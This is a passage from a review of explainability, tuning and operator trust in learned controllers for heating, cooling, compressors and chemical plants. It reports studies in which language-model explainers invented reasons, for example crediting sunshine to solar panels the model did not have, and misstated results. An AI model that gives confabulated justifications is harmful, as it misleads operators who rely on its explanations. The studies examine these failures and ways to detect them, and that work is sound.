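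The researchers also examined a network after only five rounds of training. Its most important input was compressor 1, ahead of the pressure, which they present as a sign that the network had not yet learned anything sensible. An engineer could use attribution to reject a bad controller, but a chart that looks sensible is much weaker evidence that a controller is good.

The published reward function penalizes energy use, pressure above the target and frequent switching, but not pressure that is too low. On its own, it would favour turning everything off. The network does raise output when the pressure falls, so the simulator presumably contained some other incentive that the paper leaves out. The attributions cannot show what that incentive was, but an engineer could spot the omission by reading one line of the formula.

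No operator used any of this output. Bezold and colleagues judged for themselves whether the controller's behaviour was physically plausible and left its use in a real plant to future work.

### A solar area below zero

Instead of explaining a network from outside, developers can build a controller from parameters that an engineer can check. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, did this in the month-long house test in which reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the heating energy. Their learned controller planned each day with a small model of the house:

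$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(Q + A\,I - \frac{T - T_w}{R_w} - \frac{T - T_o}{R_o}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and $Q$ is the output of the heating system. $T_w$ is the temperature of the walls and other heavy parts of the building, and $T_o$ is the outdoor temperature. $R_w$ and $R_o$ are the resistances to heat flowing from the indoor air to those parts and to the outdoors. $I$ is the strength of the sunlight, and $A$ is the solar area, roughly the size of a window that would let in the same heat.

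The controller updated these parameters every night, along with the weights its planning gave to comfort and electricity use. Over the month, the solar area drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The weight on the heat pump's electricity fell to zero, and Mulayim and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for that.

They suggest two causes for the drift in general. The controller never varied the heating to learn from the result, and the heat pump often delivered a different amount of heat from the amount planned. A hypothetical example shows how the second cause could make a solar area negative. The controller plans 6 kW of heat, but the sun warms the thermostat, which cuts the heating to 4 kW. The sun adds 1 kW, so the house receives 5 kW. If the update assumes that all 6 kW arrived, it calculates that the sun removed 1 kW. With sunlight of 0.5 kW per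 square metre, that gives a solar area of −2 m².

The controller nevertheless ran the house for a month and saved energy. One reason is that planning depends on the sum of the model's terms, so errors in separate terms can cancel. The learned model started with walls at 26.25 °C in a house normally kept at about 20 °C, so it overstated the heat coming from the walls. It also started with about half the resistance to outdoor cold that the predictive controller's model had, so it overstated the heat escaping outdoors. At 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, ignoring the sun and other heat sources, the learned model gives a net loss of 6.3 kW, compared with 5.4 kW for the predictive controller's model.

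The cancellation does not hold in all weather. At −10 °C outdoors, the same calculation gives 20.3 kW for the learned model and 12.7 kW for the other. A parameter without physical meaning may be harmless in the conditions the controller has encountered but cause large errors outside them.

The controller also measured the real temperature every hour and made a new plan, which kept errors from building up. It sent the thermostat the temperature planned for the next hour, never below 17 °C, and the manufacturer's own controls set the heat pump's power. Even the zero weight had a sensible effect, because the weight on the electric backup heater stayed high and the controller still favored the heat pump, which is much more efficient.

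Much of the 20.9% saving came from keeping the house cooler. After Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving was about 8%, compared with about 11% for predictive control, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The house averaged 18.3 °C, below the 19.5 °C average of the residents' schedule, and the residents reported discomfort three times.

The weight on comfort rose during the month and the heat pump's electricity had no weight, so anyone relying on the weights would have expected a warm house. The thermometer and the residents' complaints showed the opposite, and they were better evidence than the parameters. One possible explanation is that the model overestimated heat loss in cold weather. The controller would then have predicted that the heat pump could not keep up, planned a lower temperature and sent that to the thermostat.

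### A controller that does not know about holidays

An invented example shows what each kind of inspection can and cannot find. A learned controller heats an office, and its inputs include the time of day and an occupancy sensor. Its training data cover ordinary working days, when the office was always occupied from 7:00 to 19:00 and empty otherwise. For those data, the best policy is to keep the office at 21 °C during working hours and 17 °C the rest of the time.

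A rule based on the clock and a rule based on the sensor fit these data equally well, so training may not produce the right one. If the controller has learned to use the clock and ignore the sensor, it will heat an empty office for 12 hours on a public holiday.

The average setpoint in training was 19 °C, so the Shapley shares at 11:00 have to add up to a rise of 2 °C. As with the cooling rule earlier, each input's share depends on whether the calculation treats the inputs as unrelated.

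| Day, at 11:00 | Inputs treated as unrelated | Correlation taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Working day, office occupied | Clock +2, sensor 0 | Clock +1, sensor +1 |
| Public holiday, office empty | Clock +2, sensor 0 | Clock +3, sensor −1 |

The middle column reveals the bias because it attributes nothing to the sensor on either day. A facility manager who knew that the office was empty could see that the controller had not responded to this. The right-hand column hides the bias. On a working day, the sensor appears to matter as much as the clock. On the holiday, the controller appears to have lowered the setpoint by 1 °C because the office was empty, although it would have chosen 21 °C whatever the sensor showed. The sensor gets this share only because an empty office usually coincided with a low setpoint in the training data.

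To test whether the controller uses the occupancy sensor, an operator can take a recorded state from 11:00 on a working day, change only the sensor from occupied to empty, and run the controller on a computer. If the setpoint stays at 21 °C, the controller ignores the sensor. If other inputs also depend on occupancy, such as carbon dioxide or electricity use, they have to change too. The safest version of the test uses a complete record of a real holiday and compares the result with a working day that had similar weather.

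Butt and colleagues reject Shapley attributions for learned controllers, arguing that they are unstable because decisions form sequences. Instead, they remove an input, retrain the controller and measure how far its score falls. Their objection has some merit for a whole day's result, but the controller's output at one moment is an ordinary function of its inputs, and the shares in the table are exact.

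Retraining without an input would also miss the fault in the office. If either the sensor or the clock were removed, a new controller would use the other and score the same on ordinary days, so neither input would seem to matter. Retraining measures how well a new controller can do without an input, which is useful for deciding which sensors to buy, but it doesn't test what the existing controller relies on.

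The results for the battery are also hard to interpret. Removing humidity cut the best policy's score from 568 to 33, almost as much as removing the electricity price. With another training algorithm, removing humidity raised the score from 223 to 342. Humidity might stand in for the weather or the time of day, or one round of training may have gone badly. Butt and colleagues give a single score for each case, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

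Adding a holiday signal to the inputs might fix the office controller's problem, but the controller would also need examples of holidays, real or simulated, to learn from. The battery controller has a holiday signal, but its data run from 24 June to 25 September 2024, and the German state where the building stands has no public holidays between those dates. Unless the signal also marks weekends, it never changed, and the controller could not have learned what it means.

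### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A small decision tree for the office would contain the rule "if the time is between 7:00 and 19:00, heat to 21 °C". A facility manager could see at once that the rule ignores the occupancy sensor and add it without retraining the model. The main argument for readable models is that the person who finds an error can often correct it. In Ruddick's simulated house with a heat pump, the readable controller performed at least as well as reinforcement learning.

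One argument for using a stronger model and explaining it afterwards is that simple rules perform worse on some tasks. Ruddick acknowledges that a tree has only as many different outputs as it has leaves, so fine control needs a big tree, which is hard to read. Butt and colleagues found that their battery policy earned far more than the tree copied from it, and they recommend keeping the policy and using the tree to understand it. A plant that gave up large savings for a readable rule would lose money every day, while an operator might need to read the rule only a few times a year.

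But the gap in earnings that makes the stronger model attractive also makes the copied tree a poor explanation of it. If the tree earns a twentieth as much, it must leave out most of what makes the policy good. A tree like this may still show that the policy discharges a nearly full battery, which is worth knowing, but it cannot show why the policy makes money.

The choice therefore depends on the size of the performance gap, which developers can measure by training a readable model directly on the same task before choosing an opaque one. For a single heat pump, the evidence favours the readable model. For many batteries or machines at once, an opaque model may perform well enough to justify being harder to understand, and direct tests with known answers are then a better check than attribution charts or a copied tree. None of these studies asked operators to find a fault with each kind of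 model, so the claim that readable rules help operators do this rests on the researchers' own success in finding faults.

### When the whole pattern looks wrong

Even a correct reason for every action may not satisfy an operator. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller that ran a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity. The store lets the plant run these units when electricity is expensive and save the heat for later.

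The controller used the equipment in a way no operator would have expected. It kept the store switched on all the time, alternating rapidly between charging and discharging, and it never used the second combined heat and power unit. Each switch could have a simple explanation, such as the water in the tank having cooled. But the second unit stayed idle across the whole schedule, so an operator has no single action to ask about.

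Lademann and colleagues explain that constant use of the store kept the network stable by slowing its response to disturbances, but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. They blame missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and a discount factor that undervalued later savings. Because the controller acted every three minutes, a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, would reduce a saving 12 hours away to only 9% of its value, leaving little incentive to store heat for the evening.

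They expect operators to be less accepting of such a departure from familiar operation, though they did not ask any. An operator would have had good reason to reject this pattern. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller had cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. But in three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the old rules, and the water fell 3.5 °C short of its target temperature, compared with 1.1 °C under the old rules. The two real runs began with the storage at different temperatures, so the small cost difference means little, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

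An operator judging a pattern like this needs to see a day or more of the schedule next to what the old rules would have done. Bezold and colleagues charted this comparison for the compressors, showing each machine's output under both controllers. The chart requires no attribution method, and a machine that never runs appears as a flat line.

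## Questioning and changing a learned policy

A chart that compares the learned schedule with the old one shows an operator what the controller does differently, but not why it does so or what a third schedule would do. Researchers have built systems that let people ask such questions in ordinary words. Others have let people change the policy themselves, but the two experiments on this used video games. The closest industrial work deals with the settings of a conventional pressure controller and has so far been done only in simulation.

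### From a question to a simulation

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a set of explanation tools and tested the system on a simulated process with four water tanks and two pumps. A learned controller sets each pump's voltage every 20 seconds to hold the two lower tanks at their target levels. The pumps' effects overlap, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

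The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, plays five roles, and a question passes through them like this:

1. The coordinator reads the question with a description of the tanks, then picks a tool and its inputs, such as a time and a voltage. If no tool fits, the user gets an error message.
2. The tool, which is ordinary code, runs a calculation on the policy or a simulation of the tanks.
3. Some questions need new code. A coder writes it, an evaluator checks that the result matches the request, and a debugger suggests corrections, for up to ten attempts.
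4. The explainer turns the resulting charts into a short text.

| Question, shortened | What the system runs | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which variable contributes most at 4,020 seconds? | A Shapley attribution for each pump | Tank 2's error for pump 1, tank 1's error for pump 2 |
| What is the long-run aim? | A simulation, with the reward split by objective and time | Correct tank 2 first, then balance both tanks |
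| Why not hold the pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds? | A simulation with those voltages, then the learned policy again | Both levels move well away from their targets |
| Why not do the opposite for 200 seconds? | A simulation with the changes in voltage reversed | Both levels end up further from their targets |
| What if a simple on-off rule took over for 200 seconds? | New code for the rule, run in the simulator | More overshoot and slower settling |

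Users can also ask for a style of control, such as "more conservative". The system then smooths the original sequence of voltages:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Here $a_t$ is the original voltage, and $\alpha$ is below 1 for cautious control and above 1 for aggressive control. Suppose a pump was at 4 volts and the policy jumped to 6. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the voltage goes to 4.6 and then 5.0, while with $\alpha = 1.5$ it goes to 7.0 and then back to 5.5. If operators don't specify $\alpha$, the language model picks a value, and the answer depends on that choice.

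None of this changes the controller that runs the process. The modified policy exists only in the simulator.

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool 97.5% of the time with a few examples and 96.6% without any. The smallest model tested was right 85.0% of the time without examples. Most mistakes did little harm, because requests such as "keep the same action" fit more than one tool. But the researchers knew which tools existed when they wrote the questions. Operators would also ask about whole patterns, such as why one machine never runs, but the tools explain only particular moments.

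Writing new policies was harder. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error. Some of its programs crashed, for example because a list had the wrong length. Others ran but did not do what the user asked, such as setting pump 2 to 1.5 volts whenever tank 4 was above a certain level. The second kind of failure is worse, because the user could get a convincing chart that shows the wrong rule, and the evaluator meant to catch the error is the same language model in another role.

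Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, and no operators took part. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of language models in control engineering, still lists the effect of such tools on comprehension and decision quality as a topic for future study.

### Fluent text over a wrong explanation

The text of an explanation can be wrong even when the right tool was chosen. In the question about doing the opposite, the user asked whether opposite control would prevent an inverse response in tank 1, in which the tank's level first moves the wrong way after its target changes. Kim and colleagues report in the body of their article that opposite control relieved the problem in tank 1 at once but worsened it in tank 2. According to the full answer in their supplement, it amplified the inverse response and destabilised both tanks. The two accounts therefore disagree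 about whether opposite control helped in tank 1, which is what the user had asked.

The answer about the on-off rule may give the wrong reason for the rule's poor performance. The reason given is abrupt switching, but the rule ran pump 1 according to tank 1's error and pump 2 according to tank 2's, while the attribution indicates that the learned policy pairs them the other way round. The rule may have failed because it used the wrong pump for each tank. A second simulation with the pairs swapped would show whether this was the cause, but an operator who accepted the answer would have no reason to run one.

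Kim and colleagues also found and corrected an error in their Shapley code, which slightly changed the attributions. They say it does not affect their main conclusions. Nobody could have found the error by reading the language model's text, because the model describes whatever numbers it receives.

*Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) gives a plainer example from an earlier system for building operators, which used GPT-3.5 to turn Shapley values into text. The controller cooled a simulated office before hours when its power was limited. For one afternoon, sunshine had a Shapley value of about −302 watts, meaning that it lowered the predicted need for cooling. The text suggested that sunshine can be turned into renewable power, which might offset some of the electricity used for cooling. But the model had no solar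 panels among its inputs, and it predicted cooling, not the building's net electricity use.

The value with the odd sign was probably the most useful number in the attribution. Like the negative solar area in the house test, it could have led an engineer to a fault in the model, but the text offered a justification for it instead. Another published text mistakenly gives 1,545 watts as the model's prediction. That is the average from which the Shapley calculation starts, and adding the shares to it gives the prediction, about 2,065 watts.

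Zhang and Chen checked the explanations for the first three days of August and found that they correctly described why the controller did or did not precool. The passage about renewable energy comes from the explanation for the first of those days, so an explanation can be correct overall and still contain an invented reason. Their system also answered a "what if" question from the language model's general knowledge of buildings, without simulating the alternative. TalkToAgent is better here because its charts come from a simulation that the user can inspect even when the text is wrong.

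Both systems used models that are now old, and stronger ones make fewer mistakes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which tested texts about decisions affecting people, reports that more expensive models were more faithful to the attributions. In 86% of sign errors, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. When nothing in the data seemed to support the decision, the models invented a reason.

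Software can catch some of this. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the Shapley table. It would catch a reversed sign, but not the invented reason in the sentence about renewable energy, where the sign was correct. The method in *How good is my story?* (2024) also extracts a text's assumptions, which a designer could display as guesses added by the language model.

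We cannot expect operators to catch the rest unaided. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people assessed loan applications with advice from an AI system. Explanations in a conversation led to slightly better understanding and slightly more trust than a dashboard did. People relied too much on the advice with both, and more so when a language model ran the conversation.

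### Repairing a game-playing agent

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, let people both question and correct a learned agent that played a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. The researchers trained the agent on one level, then designed another where it failed in three places, for instance by running into enemies when coins were overhead.

A user pauses the game and asks why the agent took one action or didn't take another. The answer follows a fixed template that gives the two most relevant features of the scene, how safe the action is, the action itself and the goal it serves. When the agent ran into the enemy, the answer was that running right was certain to be safe. From this the user could see that the agent had misjudged the danger, which is a more useful diagnosis than a ranking of inputs.

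The user then edits the same template, choosing the features that matter, a better action and a goal. The system builds a small matching practice level and rewards only the chosen goal. The agent starts with the suggested action and then explores until it has reached the goal three times. The system then copies the new behaviour into every state that has the chosen features. The whole process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

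Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried it. Twelve (92%) got the agent through the level, and eight (62%) made every change they wanted. Fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried the usual remedy of rewriting the reward. This took three to seven hours for each of eight new agents. Two of those agents overcame none of the faults, and the other six overcame all but one of them.

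The study had no group that could edit without seeing explanations, so the editing alone may account for the success. The conditions also made the task easier. All thirteen participants had played the game before and could see a failure as soon as it happened. They could also replay the scene seconds after a repair, whereas an operator who corrects a digester waits hours for the result.

A patch applies wherever its description fits, so a loose description changes behaviour in situations the user never looked at. This weakness would matter more in a plant. In a cooling system like Trane's, a patch that specified only outdoor temperature and occupancy would apply whatever the other 48 measurements were. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also warn that patches with contradictory goals can produce unwanted behaviour where they overlap.

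### Editing a teammate's decision tree

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, compared editing with simply looking. They used Overcooked, a game in which a person and an agent cook and deliver soup together. Fifty people, mostly engineering students, formed five groups of ten:

| Group | Agent's policy | What happened between rounds |
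|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person changed the tree on screen |
| Automatic retraining | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes on the person's play, and the person saw the new tree |
| Viewing | Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden tree | The same tree | The person saw nothing |
| Opaque | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

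Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but sharing ingredients earned more. The trees began with two or three leaves, and editors could expand them to 16.

The viewing and hidden-tree groups had the same agent, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores in either kitchen. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, editors outscored viewers, and their scores rose over the four rounds. In the kitchen with the barrier, editing did not significantly improve scores, and the editors' scores fell after the first round before recovering.

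The neural network beat all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier, and every group except the editors in the other kitchen. But it was a better player from the start: with simulated partners, it had scored 403 against the tree's 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 against 171 in the second. The result therefore measures how much performance is lost by using a readable policy that is weaker to begin with, and provides little evidence about the effect of explanation itself. In the second kitchen, the editors closed enough of the gap that the remaining difference was not significant, although it is easy to miss a real difference with groups of ten. No group there came close to the 408 points that two simple scripted agents earned by sharing ingredients.

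People who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. The editor's usability ratings averaged 58 but varied widely. Plant operators know their process better than they know decision trees, so an editor for them should probably use schedules, limits and priorities.

### The smallest change that meets the specification

A compressor's pressure loop gives engineers far less freedom to experiment than a game. If the pressure rises too far, the flow can reverse, a dangerous condition called surge. Guerrero, González and Rojas (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control*, look for the smallest adjustment that makes an unsatisfactory loop acceptable. Their controller is an ordinary PID, but the same question arises for any controller with a few adjustable numbers:

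$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{T}}\; d(\theta, \theta_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \text{ meeting the specification}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the present list of gains, $\theta$ is a candidate list, and $d$ is the distance between them. $\mathcal{T}$ is the trusted region, a set of gains near the present ones and similar to those with which the plant has already run safely. To pass, the loop's response to a step change in its target must rise within 20 seconds, settle within 50, overshoot by at most 20% and end within 0.01 of the target. The solution is a counterfactual explanation of why the loop fails, and it also shows how to repair the loop.

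Take an invented loop with two gains. The proportional gain $K_p$, which sets the reaction to the present error, is 3.90. The integral gain $K_i$, which sets the reaction to the accumulated error, is 1.10. The loop overshoots by 25%, and near these settings the overshoot in per cent is

$$25 - 20\,\Delta K_p + 40\,\Delta K_i$$

where $\Delta$ marks a change from the present value. Reaching 20% takes a reduction of 5 points. Since $K_i$ has twice the effect of $K_p$, the shortest route moves it twice as far, in the opposite direction.

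| Change | $K_p$ | $K_i$ | Overshoot | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains | 3.95 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.112 |
| Only $K_i$ | 3.90 | 0.975 | 20% | 0.125 |
| Only $K_p$ | 4.15 | 1.10 | 20% | 0.250 |
| Both gains, with $K_i$ at least 1.02 | 3.99 | 1.02 | 20% | 0.120 |

The first row is the answer if it lies within the trusted region. If the plant has never run with $K_i$ below 1.02, the answer is the last row, which requires a slightly larger change but keeps $K_i$ within the range already tried.

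In a real plant nobody has a formula for the overshoot, so the method has to learn where the boundary lies. Guerrero and colleagues start with 30 earlier sets of gains, estimated from plant records and labelled as passing or failing. A classifier uses them to estimate $f(\theta)$, the probability that a new set would pass. The method then looks for gains with a low value of

$$J(\theta) = d(\theta,\theta_0) + \lambda\,|f(\theta) - 0.5| + \beta\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert_1$$

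and discards any that look unlike the records. The middle term draws the search towards the boundary between passing and failing. The last term adds up the sizes of the individual changes, which favours adjusting few gains. On the boundary of the invented loop, with $\beta = 1$, changing both gains costs 0.112 + 0.150 = 0.262 and changing only $K_i$ costs 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.250, so the method would leave $K_p$ alone. After choosing a candidate, it runs a short test with the loop still in control, adds the result to the data and repeats.

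Guerrero and colleagues ran the search 100 times from each of six starting points, and it always found gains that passed, after an average of 12 to 18 tests. In one case, it brought the overshoot under the limit by raising $K_p$ from 3.864 to 3.916, lowering $K_i$ from 1.112 to 1.007, and making small changes to two other settings. In another, with two linked controllers, the settling time fell from 66 to 21 seconds. These results and the plant records all came from simulation.

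Engineers have reason to be wary of the "smallest" change. The method stops at the edge of the specification, so a little wear or noise could push the loop back into failure. Aiming for 18% overshoot in the invented loop would take changes of +0.07 and −0.14 and leave some margin. The distance also measures absolute rather than proportional change. In the case with two controllers, one integral gain rose by only 0.33, from 0.136 to 0.466, but this more than tripled the gain, which few engineers would consider a minor adjustment.

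### What tuning needs that trust does not

Operators at the butadiene column came to trust a controller that they could only watch or switch off. To tune a controller, they also need a setting they can adjust. Operators can't interpret the thousands of weights in a neural network, so developers have to build the setting in. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did this for an Overcooked agent by adding inputs that reward or penalise particular tasks, such as delivering dishes, and varying them at random during training. A player could then set each task to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage" to change the agent's behaviour without retraining. A cooling controller could have a similar setting for how strongly to avoid starting chillers.

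Explanations can help people decide which setting to change. In *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024) generate rules that identify for an engineer which parameters still need tuning and which to leave alone. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and text in a tuning task and found that having an explanation mattered more than its format.

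People also need to preview the effect of a change. TalkToAgent's simulations let them do this, and the interactive forecast graph would do the same for digester operators. The people who edited trees in Overcooked had to play the next round to find out what their change did, which is acceptable in a game but not on a compressor. A preview should also show how closely earlier previews matched what the plant did.

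Limits on harm must hold even when the preview is wrong. The trusted region limits the settings, while the limits Trane's engineers agreed with facility managers also apply to temperatures and flows. A plant needs both kinds because gains that were safe for years may become unsafe when the equipment changes.

Finally, there has to be a way to undo a change. An engineer can restore two old gains in seconds. Undoing one of several overlapping patches is harder, and the system would have to store every version of the policy. Restoring the old settings also does not reverse their effects on the process. A digester keeps responding for hours to alkali that an operator has already added, so on slow equipment operators still need to preview changes.

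### Can experts make a good policy worse?

People can adjust a learned policy, and they may like the result. McDonald and Gonzalez had 116 people play a game with agents they could adjust and agents they could not. At equal scores, players rated the adjustable agent as more effective and more enjoyable. In four of the game's five kitchens, many players chose settings even though others scored as well or better on average. They tended to encourage one task and discourage another, which the researchers interpret as a preference for a predictable partner. Operators might reasonably give up some energy savings for a controller that is easier to supervise, but they should see how much they are giving up.

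People can also improve on a model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a pilot study by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a readable model that the researchers had deliberately weakened. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model alone. A chat assistant helped them no more than a fixed list of questions and answers. The model's flaws were easy to spot, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. An operator has less to correct in a well-tuned controller and is more likely to make it worse.

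One safeguard is to have the algorithm propose several promising but different options and let an expert pick one. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) reports that this improved results across a range of simulated expert ability, presumably because even a poor choice came from a good list. But an expert cannot use such a list to introduce something the algorithm has no data about, such as the wildfire smoke that led staff in California to close their dampers.

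Automatic reversal has the same gap. When Paleja and colleagues let the agent retrain itself, they kept the old tree if the new one scored worse in simulation. In the Californian building, a similar rule would have reopened the dampers, because closing them uses more energy and the score did not include smoke. When an operator makes a deliberate change, it is safer to keep it within the plant's hard limits, display its estimated cost, and ask the operator to confirm it again at the end of the shift.

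## Experiments on trust and performance in simulated control tasks

In a simulator, researchers can take a tool away from half the operators to see what difference it makes, which is seldom possible on a running plant. They can also give everyone the same valve fault. The most detailed experiments used a simulated formaldehyde plant, where people handled faults with and without advice from an AI system. In other experiments, researchers told people where an AI system tends to fail, or gave them wrong explanations of correct advice.

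### Three faults at a formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, and the designers made some of them irrelevant on purpose. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe three faults that participants had to handle:

- The automatic nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails. The pressure falls unless the participant sets the nitrogen flow by hand.
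- The main source of nitrogen fails. The backup takes two minutes to start, and the participant has to slow the pump in the meantime.
- Cooling fails in the heat-recovery section, which nobody can repair from the control room. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague works on the fault, and alarms flood in.

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 people into four groups. The participants' average age was 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering.

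| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

All participants trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then faced the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest, in tests of 15 to 18 minutes. Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI system, so comparing them isolates its effect. The papers report either 23 or 25 people in group 4, and the main performance results come from 21 people in each of groups 3 and 4.

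### How the system reached its advice

Most of the system was not learned. Its core is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that also contains the decisions an operator can make and the cost of each outcome. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it largely from the plant's physical equations. To detect a fault, it measures whether the observations $e_1, \dots, e_n$ contradict each other:

$$\text{conf}(e_1,\dots,e_n) = \log\frac{P(e_1)\times\cdots\times P(e_n)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n)}$$

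The numerator is the probability of the observations if they were independent, and the denominator is the actual probability that they occur together. A positive result indicates a conflict.

Suppose the nitrogen valve is on automatic 80% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The result is log(0.08/0.01) = 2.1, which indicates a conflict. Suppose also that a fault in the automatic control has a probability of 1% and always makes the flow low when the valve is on automatic. All three then occur together 0.8% of the time, and including the fault lowers the result to log(0.0008/0.008) = −2.3. The fault explains the conflict, so the system reports the fault.

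The diagram then evaluates the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and selects the actions with the lowest expected cost. It can give only a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for that fault narrows the range to one value, such as 5.6. If the learned value falls outside the range, the participant sees only the range.

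A box on the screen shows the fault, its likely consequences and a few steps to take. Operators can use this kind of explanation more directly than a list of input weights because it gives the cause of the problem in the plant. However, the diagnosis can be wrong at first. When the main nitrogen source fails, the system initially attributes the problem to the control valve, and it revises the diagnosis only if the flow is still low ten seconds later.

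Group 3 had neither the advice nor the explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

### Faster responses until the alarms flood in

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report these average times:

| Fault | Switch to manual, without AI | Switch to manual, with AI | Response time, without AI | Response time, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
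| Nitrogen source | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Reactor cooling | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

For the first two faults, people with the AI system acted much sooner, although the difference for the first fault was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Some of the gain probably came from early warning, because the system could identify a fault before any alarm sounded, while people in group 3 had only the alarms and their own reading of the displays. An earlier alarm without advice might have produced much of the same gain.

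Acting sooner did not clearly prevent failures. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in error rates between groups 3 and 4 for any fault. When the nitrogen source failed, the AI group had less serious consequences, such as less air getting into the tank.

In the third test, with the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues (2025) define response time differently for this fault, as how long a participant kept the temperature from spiking, so longer is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

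The form of the advice may explain why it stopped helping. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, show that the recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep entering new values while alarms were sounding. Google's data-centre operators found it tiring to carry out recommendations by hand even without an emergency. Abbas and colleagues suggest that either the system or people should handle such cases alone, but they tested neither option with participants.

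Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using such systems when time pressure keeps operators from following the ordinary procedures. However, the system helped least during the alarm flood, which was that kind of situation.

Colouring alarms by priority, a much simpler change, may have helped more. This was the only difference between groups 1 and 2, and fewer members of group 2 failed in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). But this comparison involved 31 statistical tests, which would produce one or two results below 0.05 by chance. The AI group's faster reactions to the first two faults are better supported, with p-values that round to zero.

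### Less frustration, and perhaps less awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI system reduced workload, but their questionnaire results only partly support this. They used the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the system, and the overall score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

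The most worrying result is that the AI group scored significantly lower overall on situation awareness. The researchers measured this by asking participants three questions during each test, without pausing the simulation, and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Participants' own ratings of their awareness did not differ between the groups.

However, the groups got different questions. The researchers asked people without the AI system which alarm needed attention first, and later why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do. They asked the AI group what the system's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Someone in the AI group could understand the plant well and still summarize the suggestion poorly.

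The third question, asked after the intervention, was the same for everyone: "Now that you have done this, what will change in the system, and why?" The AI group also scored significantly lower on this question. This is the best evidence that people who followed the advice understood the process less well, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers scored the answers themselves and presumably knew who had used the AI system.

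Eye tracking showed that people with the AI system looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures, which could explain their lower awareness scores. The procedures take longer to read, but they lead the reader through the diagnosis. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the system increased awareness, but they report lower scores in their results section. They found that people who rated the system as more explainable tended to be more aware. Better explanations might have kept people informed, or people who already understood the plant might have found the explanations easier to follow.

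### Advice that is never wrong

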